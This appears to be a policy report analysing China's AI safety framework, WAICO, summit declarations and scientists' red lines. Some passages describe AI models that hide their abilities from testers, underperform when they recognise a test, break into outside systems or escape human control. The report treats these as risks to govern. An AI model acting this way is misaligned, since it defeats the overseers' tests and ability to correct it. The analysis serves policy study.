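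Two differences between the principles in versions 1.0 and 3.0 matter for the whole document. Version 1.0 called for timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the corresponding list in 3.0 includes risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). Version 3.0 also has a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. This principle singles out the risk of agents' behaviour running out of control, and the longest of the three appendices is a framework for managing agents.

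Lee raises an important question that "human control" leaves open: "whose control?" A company or a ministry could satisfy the principle while using AI against other people. This matters less for the narrower purpose of preventing runaway AI, because any controller would need systems that obey and can be switched off.

### Innovation first, and a complaint about export controls

The general principles of 3.0 call innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence gives development and security equal weight and makes preventing risk the starting point and purpose of the work. These aims are hard to rank, and an official could cite the sentence to support almost any decision. The first principle, which is more practical, encourages innovation and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new technology under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. Version 1.0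 also gave priority to innovation, and the stronger warnings of 2026 didn't change that.

Version 3.0 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk. TC260 wrote that "individual countries" use technology monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development, and that they maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. This probably refers to the American chip controls. Version 1.0 had a similar entry, so the complaint predates recent events. Both versions list this risk among the inherent risks of AI, alongside software flaws and hidden backdoors.

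In this entry, *anquan* means security of supply. A chip shortage threatens Chinese developers' business, but it doesn't make a model more likely to escape human control, and it might even slow the development of dangerous abilities. The obvious remedy is for China to build up its own chip industry, so it would be a misreading to treat every risk in the catalogue as a reason for caution.

The treatment of open and closed models may also reflect Chinese interests. TC260 criticised closed models because their makers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders find hard to audit. Many leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so this criticism applies more to their American competitors. But TC260 also acknowledged that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards in open models, and that developers can't repair every copy after release. Sheehan and Singer called the discussion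 in 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese treatment of risks from open weights, but they found its remedy, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, unsatisfying.

The passage in 3.0 most relevant to mutual restraint is a promise to "actively study" consensus norms (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The Chinese word for norms, *zhunze* (准则), can mean anything from firm rules to loose guidelines, and it is translated as "principles" in the English title of another appendix. The promise could lead to an agreement that certain systems are too dangerous to build or, equally, to a statement that everyone should be careful. It does not yet commit China to either.

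The corresponding paragraph in version 1.0 contained no such promise, but it did mention safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which the paragraph in 3.0 omits. The omission probably means little, since national security remains in the first principle. Version 3.0 also names WAICO, the world AI organisation that China founded in July 2026, as a platform for cooperation, so the drafters probably expected any shared norms to come from bodies in which China has a large say.

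*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) recounts that Version 3.0 came out on the same day that a foreign ministry spokesman rebuked an American AI executive's warnings about the technology. The timing doesn't show that either was a reply to the other. All three versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, and a document this long can't have been drafted in a few days.

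### Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick

The framework is non-binding, so there is no penalty for ignoring it. Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" and 2.0 more of an instruction manual. Sheehan and Singer compared 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, but they expected China to turn its guidance into technical standards and regulation much faster.

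There was already some evidence for this. In January 2025, four months after 1.0 appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October it had completed some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Labelling is easier to standardise than loss of control, though, because an inspector can see whether a label is there, while tests for loss of control would have to work even on a model that is trying to pass them.

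Companies may also feel pressure to follow the guidance before it becomes a standard. In the English version of his interview, Wen calls 3.0 a benchmark that regulators "may follow". His Chinese wording, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), is stronger. He calls the framework a measuring stick (标尺) that regulators can hold up against a company, and says companies must therefore meet it themselves first. Wen is a scholar and can't speak for the CAC, but his description is plausible. A Chinese AI company needs the regulator's goodwill for many other things, so openly disregarding advice the regulator had supervised would be risky.

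He also thinks companies will earn users' trust by following the guidance. That incentive is likely to work better against privacy problems and false answers, which users notice, than against hidden abilities in unreleased models.

### What a developer with a dangerous model would have to do

Suppose a Chinese company finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks and performs worse whenever it recognises a test. Under Version 3.0, the company's safety staff could call this "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期) and would have an official reason to raise it with their managers. The company would then grade the risk and choose measures suited to that grade.

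The grading could understate the risk from an unreleased model. The grade still depends on a system's intended use, its intelligence and the scale of its use. Such a model has no customers and perhaps no settled purpose, so it could score low on scale and intended use however capable it was. Yet it can do harm before release if the company lets it write code or run experiments inside the company's network. Graders would have to weight intelligence heavily to catch this risk.

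The company would also have to test the model and prepare for emergencies. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which China's national radio republished from state television's news app, officials and experts described three layers of checking: the company's own assessment, third-party verification, and repeat or spot checks by regulators. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems. According to Geopolitechs, the more than 30 measures in 2.0 include a way for developers to go back to an earlier version of a model.

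These steps could delay a release, and going back to an earlier version could waste expensive work. But neither 央广网's account of company duties nor Geopolitechs' summary includes a duty to stop training when a dangerous ability appears, or to get approval before a larger training run. Under version 1.0, a company could cross the threshold for powerful systems as long as it registered and maintained safeguards. A circuit breaker would interrupt a misbehaving system, but the company could repair it and carry on.

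The framework comes closest to a power to stop development in 3.0, which promises timely measures against risks to human survival. A regulator who wanted to halt a project could cite this principle, but it doesn't define what would trigger such measures or who would decide. The regulator would need a binding law to force an unwilling company to comply.

The checks are also incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the state television report republished by 央广网 that there was an urgent need to develop routine professional testing of safety guardrails, as well as tests for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, so a company could follow the guidance and still fail to detect the ability it was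 testing for.

### Concern, but how much priority?

Sheehan and Singer make the most careful case for taking the framework seriously. They concluded that the CAC wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese readers, which matters because a document written for foreigners could be little more than diplomacy. TC260 released it at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had led to Chinese technical standards. There is also some evidence that it was meant for foreigners. Version 2.0 has an official English translation, and China presented the first version as a way to carry out its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for other countries.

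This makes the framework better evidence of concern than a speech abroad. A government has little reason to fill its instructions to its own regulators and engineers with dangers it doesn't believe in. But the framework is much weaker evidence that China is willing to hold back on AI. Its guidance for Chinese developers is fairly specific about some safeguards, but it doesn't require China to give up any ground in the AI race, and foreigners can't check whether companies follow it. Sheehan and Singer didn't think version 2.0 laid the groundwork for any particular international agreement. They thought Beijing hoped to develop AI both quickly and safely, through standards and testing, without burdensome new rules.

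A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a similar assessment before 3.0 came out, citing 2.0 as one sign that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda. The speaker thought the leadership had accepted that it needed to think the subject through but hadn't made up its mind.

Lee is more sceptical, arguing that the main tension in Chinese policy is between the speed of adoption and the Party's control over information and society, and that frontier risk is a much lower priority than either. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026 in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more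 domestic technology, but did not propose slowing development.

The head of an intelligence service can be expected to put political security first, so the essay alone is little evidence of what the CAC's technical experts think. Lee's point about power is harder to answer. She accepts that the CAC's guidance recognises loss of control, but finds that the people who work on such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. She adds that Chinese developers worry more about breaking rules on political content, which could damage their business immediately, than about a future threshold for dangerous abilities.

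These two readings overlap, since Sheehan and Singer also expect content controls to remain prominent. They differ mainly on whether the experts' concern will turn into requirements. In November 2026, China was preparing safety standards covering AI systems from development to use, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The reports included no timetable and did not indicate whether a model that failed a safety test would have to be withheld from release.

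## What did China propose to other countries in 2025, and what came of it?

TC260 wrote its framework mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. China has mostly offered other countries access to AI, with some safety measures attached. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. Safe AI is one of the organisation's aims, but its functions are forms of cooperation, such as sharing technology and aligning standards, and do not include limiting what members develop.

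### The principles of 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023*.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks developers to make AI more explainable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It calls for a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. It also asks all countries, and especially major powers, to be "prudent and responsible" in developing military AI. This last request is the closest the Initiative comes to a call for restraint, because it covers research as well as use and applies to China too, but any army could claim that it was already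 being prudent.

China was more definite about access, saying that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that AI technology should be available under open-source terms, which let anyone use and adapt it. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The second phrase fits the American controls on chip exports, which had begun a year earlier. China also supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

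China spent 2024 gathering support at the United Nations. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia chair the group behind it, which brings together eighty countries and UN bodies. So by 2025 China could take a larger proposal to an audience made up mostly of countries that wanted help using AI.

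### Thirteen points, one of them on safety

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the same month as the White House's Action Plan. The conference adopted it as a call to "all parties". Its 13 points cover six subjects.

| Subject | Points | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and adoption | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Faster innovation; AI in factories, farming, health care and public services |
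| Shared resources | 4, 5, 6 | Data centres and clean power; open-source platforms; better data |
| Help for developing countries | 12 | Joint laboratories, training, events that match suppliers with buyers |
| Energy and environment | 7 | Efficient chips and algorithms; common energy and water standards |
| Standards and institutions | 8, 11, 13 | Technical standards; two new UN bodies on AI; dialogue among companies and researchers |
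| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response |

Only point 10 is mainly about safety. It recommends prompt risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and stricter management of riskier systems. It also recommends that countries share information about safety threats and prepare emergency responses together. They should also spend more on research, make AI easier to interpret, and prevent misuse by tracing how people use AI services. Much of the rest is about protecting personal and training data.

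Several other points mention safety in passing. Under point 9, governments would regularly assess the AI systems they use in public services. Under point 12, countries would build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. These platforms could matter more than the brief mention suggests, because a country has to learn how another runs its tests before it can accept the results. Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on frontier AI would need the same knowledge.

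The 13 points contain no request to limit development. Point 2 encourages "bold experimentation", and point 4 calls for faster construction of computing power around the world. In a passage about open-source software, point 5 recommends avoiding "redundant investment", but the concern there is waste. An official might still cite the phrase against ten companies training ten similar models.

The plan also omits the 2023 Initiative's request for prudence with military AI and its sentence about human control, although the plan's preamble mentions "controllability". China replaced its attack on coercive measures with a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The drafters probably wanted a text that almost any government could support, which makes it poor evidence of willingness to hold back. A government determined to win the AI race could carry out all of point 10 and keep training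 bigger models.

### Li Qiang's proposal

Li opened the conference before representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he listed made-up answers, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI as dangers. He wanted wider agreement on how to balance development and security, called global governance fragmented, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation to help fix it. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai. In the official summary of the speech, translated by Geopolitechs, Li also recalled Xi's remark that AI was on the verge of explosive growth.

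Chinese officials described the new body as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. But the proposal was a change from 2023, when China had supported talks within the UN on establishing an institution. China could decide the purposes and location of an organisation outside the UN system without negotiating with the United States.

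The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed the proposal early, arguing in an editorial that such a body was in every country's interest and that governments "should get on board", as quoted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*. In May 2026, Basu still found the proposal short on practical details. In June, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China welcomed all parties to join. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that no country formally announced it would join until the signing.

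### What 29 countries signed

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China as a founder of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 29 founding countries. Twelve are in Asia, including China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, and ten are in Africa, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

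Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement has four stated purposes: AI that puts people first and is available to all, an open and "non-discriminatory" environment for developing it, a narrower gap between rich and poor countries, and a common response to AI's risks. WAICO's functions are more practical, and include matching members who need AI with members who supply it, helping them train people, and encouraging joint research and open-source projects. It will also align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, and work with the UN and other organisations.

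Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes, but none of its functions is specifically about safety. The closest is aligning rules and standards, which could include safety tests if the members want them. Magliveras describes no power to inspect developers, approve models or cap training. The three work priorities SESEC lists for WAICO aren't specifically about safety either: building members' AI skills, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN.

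The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI. Fear of a rival's military advantage is one of the strongest reasons to race, so China and the United States would have to address that fear outside WAICO.

WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in full once a year and elects its own chair. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and they are supposed to decide by consensus. If they have tried everything and still disagree, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but that is just under two-thirds.)

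Magliveras mentions no veto for China, so other members could in principle outvote it. But China has far more influence than its one vote suggests, because it devised the organisation, hosts it, and supplies much of the technology and training that other members hope to get.

The agreement takes effect once only three signatories have ratified it, or formally accepted it as binding. Magliveras warned that WAICO could then start work with three members, a quorum of two and decisions that need only one vote. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but his larger worry is reasonable. If few of the other signatories ratify the agreement, WAICO will be a world organisation in name only.

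Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and the Council may take account of how rich they are. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international bodies, companies and individuals, and can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort WAICO's aims. That condition will matter if an AI company offers money, because WAICO finds customers for AI companies.

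### Who stayed out

No Western or strongly Western-aligned country joined, and the foreign-affairs magazine India's World expected none to. India isn't on SESEC's list either. Thailand's prime minister attended the conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, but Thailand hasn't signed.

The explanations come mostly from analysts. Magliveras points out that the European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, which gives it little reason to join another rule-making body. Basu thinks many developing countries want to deal with China, the EU and the United States at the same time and are wary of ideological quarrels. He noted in May 2026 that they used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing China's new institutions. The signatures two months later weaken that observation, though a country can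 sign to get the training places and ignore the rest.

The United States objected to more than China's leading role, and President Trump would probably not have wanted to join an identical organisation based in Geneva. At a UN dialogue on AI the week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

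Because the United States is absent from WAICO, the two powers can't use it to agree to mutual restraint. At most, it could prepare rules for China to bring to talks with Washington, or show what China would accept for itself.

### After the signing

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That made 37 signatories. If all of them ratify, the quorum will be 25, and 17 votes could be enough for a decision. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership enormously, mainly in the Global South.

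The organisation was slower to form. SESEC described it as still settling its leadership after the eight had joined, and in late August Magliveras referred to its entry into force as a future event.

China's own promises were more concrete. Xi opened the conference on 17 July and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised new cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Chatham House reports that, on safety, he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. Two months later, TC260 put almost the same list into the fifth principle of Framework 3.0. This is modest evidence that the Chinese government tells foreigners much the same thing about controlling AI as it tells its own companies.

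Chinese ministries released two further action plans at the same conference. The NDRC (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued one on international cooperation. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Like most of the NDRC's work on AI, the plan focuses on spreading the technology.

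The other plan covers AI ethics, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped guide it. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* lists ethical oversight from design to use, rules that vary with risk, and research on making AI explainable and less biased. The plan would give extra protection to women, children, older people and people with disabilities. Each country would choose an approach that suits its circumstances, which leaves little basis for objecting to what another country builds. Neither summary mentions a limit on frontier development.

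The conference chair's statement, issued on the opening day, went slightly further than the 2025 plan. In it, the chair asked countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The 2025 plan had no separate recommendation for the most capable systems, which worry safety researchers most.

### Could WAICO spread safety rules?

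Supporters point out that most countries have no part in deciding how AI develops. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at the launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Magliveras disapproves of how China set it up, but he sees little of substance happening at the UN, where nobody is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. Basu expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and take it to the UN, though he expects the result to favour state control over individual rights.

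WAICO could also make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing, which the researcher Veronika Blablová argues would benefit people everywhere. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, she cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. Chinese models are already used across the developing world, and Alibaba's Qwen models alone have had nearly a billion downloads. Many governments there have few people who could test such models.

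Her argument depends on which tests WAICO spreads. A ministry that copied the political-content tests that Chinese regulators require would get better at censorship but not at detecting models that hide their abilities. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, expects WAICO to make China's state-centred approach seem normal by training officials and setting standards, and expects members to then promote that approach in more influential bodies. Training courses could teach both kinds of testing, so the published standards will be better evidence than attendance numbers of which tests WAICO spreads.

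Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly a rule-making body. She sees it as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries, and expects Chinese norms to spread through the models and data centres.

### Or is it a coalition for access?

The other reading is that access to technology holds the members together. China has good reason to offer it. Just before the 2026 conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone can download and modify. In August, Chatham House placed it in the top three on one index of model performance and put its price well below those of its American rivals. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, thinks China aims to make open models the world's default and so take customers and pricing power from American companies. She adds that the strategy may leave the Chinese companies with hardly any profit.

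Opposition to American export controls is part of the same offer. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi objected in his speech to the "overstretching" of national security and said that AI development should not be a solo performance by one country. A Chinese research institute quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasted an open and inclusive path centred on WAICO with an American path built on export controls and exclusive groups.

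Pakistan gave the clearest example of how a member might use this argument. Its foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI. The heads of American AI companies were asking for shared rules at the same meeting. Pakistan also warned against safety measures that turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a barely disguised attack on American chip controls, or on regulation that would favour a few top models over open ones. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington that week.

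One member's speech isn't WAICO's policy, and Pakistan would want better technology without Chinese prompting. But the warning shows what kinds of limits such a coalition would resist. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would deprive its members of something they use. A cap on the largest training runs would harm Pakistan much less, since it has no frontier developer, and might keep it from falling further behind. So a government could sincerely make both of Pakistan's statements and still support some forms of mutual restraint.

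Supporters of WAICO can argue that the suspicion is justified. Roytburg observes that the heavy testing and verification American companies propose is easiest for a few rich companies to afford. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the same Security Council meeting that OpenAI's models had attacked his company that summer. He said that when his staff tried to use closed American models for defense, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open Chinese one. His story is a good argument against relying only on closed models, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attackers had an equally good open model with its safeguards removed.

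An agreement can also combine access to technology with restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that renounce nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. WAICO offers its members AI technology without requiring them to renounce anything or accept inspections. The agreement's text therefore better supports the view that WAICO is meant to widen access to AI than the view that it will lead to safety rules, which is a prediction about what its Council will do later. The Council could start on safety without amending the agreement, since it can create working groups, and one on testing frontier models would be an obvious choice.

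China may find its offer hard to keep. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. Restricting downloads would make Chinese models less attractive to WAICO's members. That would be a real sacrifice, but it would signal restraint only if the purpose were to contain dangerous abilities. A government might equally restrict downloads to keep valuable technology at home.

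A WAICO limit on frontier AI would be easier to interpret. Most members have little AI industry, so the limit would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies. China could propose one without waiting for the United States, but it would then be holding back alone, the outcome each side in an assurance game most wants to avoid.

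## What have Chinese scientists, companies and officials agreed to in safety talks?

China has also joined safety talks organised by other governments and independent scientists. Its scientists have gone furthest, signing statements that ask governments to ban certain kinds of AI system. The Chinese government has signed general declarations and made one narrow promise about nuclear weapons. The Chinese company Zhipu promised in May 2024 not to develop a model whose dangers it couldn't contain, but the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed that December doesn't include this commitment.

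### What the governments signed

| Text | Date | China | United States | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control of nuclear weapons |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
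| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Testing, accountability and incident reports |

On the opening day of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). They accepted that many of the risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", a line quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The declaration commits its signatories to very little. The United States made winning the AI race its stated aim in 2025 without breaking anything it had signed at Bletchley, and China could do the same.

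Governments at the next summit, in Seoul, issued three texts, and China signed none of them. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and an annex to it. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would try to develop shared risk thresholds, beyond which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, gives the examples of helping someone acquire a chemical or biological weapon and evading human oversight. Any limit on frontier AI would need agreement on what counts as too dangerous. The ministers set no thresholds in Seoul, but hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in France.

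That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the final statement, including China but not the United States or Britain. In the trust and safety paragraph of the AI Action Summit statement, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The paragraph contains no thresholds and doesn't mention loss of control, and Britain refused to sign even though it had started the summits. China's signature and the American refusal are therefore only weak evidence of whether either country is willing to hold back.

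The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), dated 9 November 2026, is much closer to what safety researchers want. It came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, including for loss of control. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments and companies also agreed to share information about serious incidents, including failures to control an AI system.

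The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. Macron said in a statement that about 20 countries had joined by 30 November (Sina Finance, 2026).

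Neither list includes a Chinese company, Google or Meta. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion without signing. Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so the Call wouldn't have required China or the United States to slow down. Its passage on open models would also have placed little burden on Chinese developers. Companies agreed that users' ability to strip the safeguards from published models needs attention, but they wanted to keep the benefits of publishing weights. By November the two governments had an official dialogue, so their absence from Paris doesn't show that either had lost interest in safety.

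### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first round of talks devoted to AI. The meeting appears to have produced little. In August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. That month, Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the two governments had agreed on little about frontier AI except who should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

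The Geneva talks may have helped bring about that exception. MIRI records that Xi and Biden publicly agreed six months after Geneva that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan had also discussed AI safety commitments with Xi in August, between the Geneva talks and the leaders' meeting. But the leaders might have reached the same agreement without the Geneva talks.

Another defence of the talks is that a first meeting lets officials find out whom they are dealing with, which is useful with China because about a dozen bodies there share the work on AI. But the benefit fades if the same people don't meet again, and many of the American officials left government after the US election.

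The nuclear statement does better on the tests for a credible signal than any of the summit declarations, because it is specific and applies to the two countries' own armed forces. But it required hardly any sacrifice. A leader who alone can order a nuclear strike has good reasons not to hand that power to a machine, whatever a rival does. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The promise also covers only one use of AI. Each military can still use AI to analyse warnings and advise the people who decide, and each country can train models as powerful as it likes.

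### The scientists' red lines

Scientists have been able to ask for more because they were committing only themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-known Track 2 talks on AI, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments. Two of the four founders, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

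At the first meeting, Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe both before training a system and before releasing it. Russell agreed, and said that developers who couldn't do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In the same account, their Chinese co-founders took milder positions, with Zhang calling on governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research and Yao calling for a global effort to make progress safe.

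The group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and agreed on a list of red lines, things no AI system should be able to do. The scientists wanted countries to enforce them through national regulation and international cooperation, according to a summary of the statement by IDAIS (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* restates the red lines as a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. Two further lines covered help with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. The signatories included Yao, Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

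A strict version of the red lines on deception and cyberattacks could apply to some existing models, which developers would then have to fix or withdraw. TC260's Framework 3.0 cites reports of models that hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside computer systems. To enforce the red lines, regulators would also need tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool, and those don't exist yet.

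In Venice later in 2024, the scientists focused on enforcement. They wanted frontier developers to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. An international body could eventually set standards and verify that each country was enforcing them. Countries could let only compliant developers into their markets, according to Noema. Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Yao and Hinton signed both the Beijing and Venice statements, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

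The Venice proposal is the closest that prominent Chinese and Western figures have come to jointly describing mutual restraint. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must stop if the proof fails, and it includes outside verification. If governments adopted it, it would pass all four tests for a credible signal except perhaps the one on sacrifice, though a developer would still stand to lose a great deal if a model failed. None of the signatories could promise that governments would adopt it.

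Hinton, Yao and others met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they discussed misalignment, in which an AI system's aims differ from those its makers intended, and urged international cooperation.

The emphasis had changed by the London meeting in 2026. The signatories, who again included Yao and Zhang, warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. According to Tsinghua University, they asked states to treat the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them. They mentioned loss of control mainly as one of the larger problems still ahead.

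Beijing and Washington could accept the London requests more easily than the Venice ones. Neither wants criminals or terrorists to have such tools, and both could work to prevent that while continuing to race. The London statement is therefore a promising basis for cooperation on managing risk, but neither government would learn much from it about whether the other was willing to slow down.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University both contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, alongside staff from Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom. In April 2026, Zeng and the government adviser Xue Lan joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying there that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Zeng also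 signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

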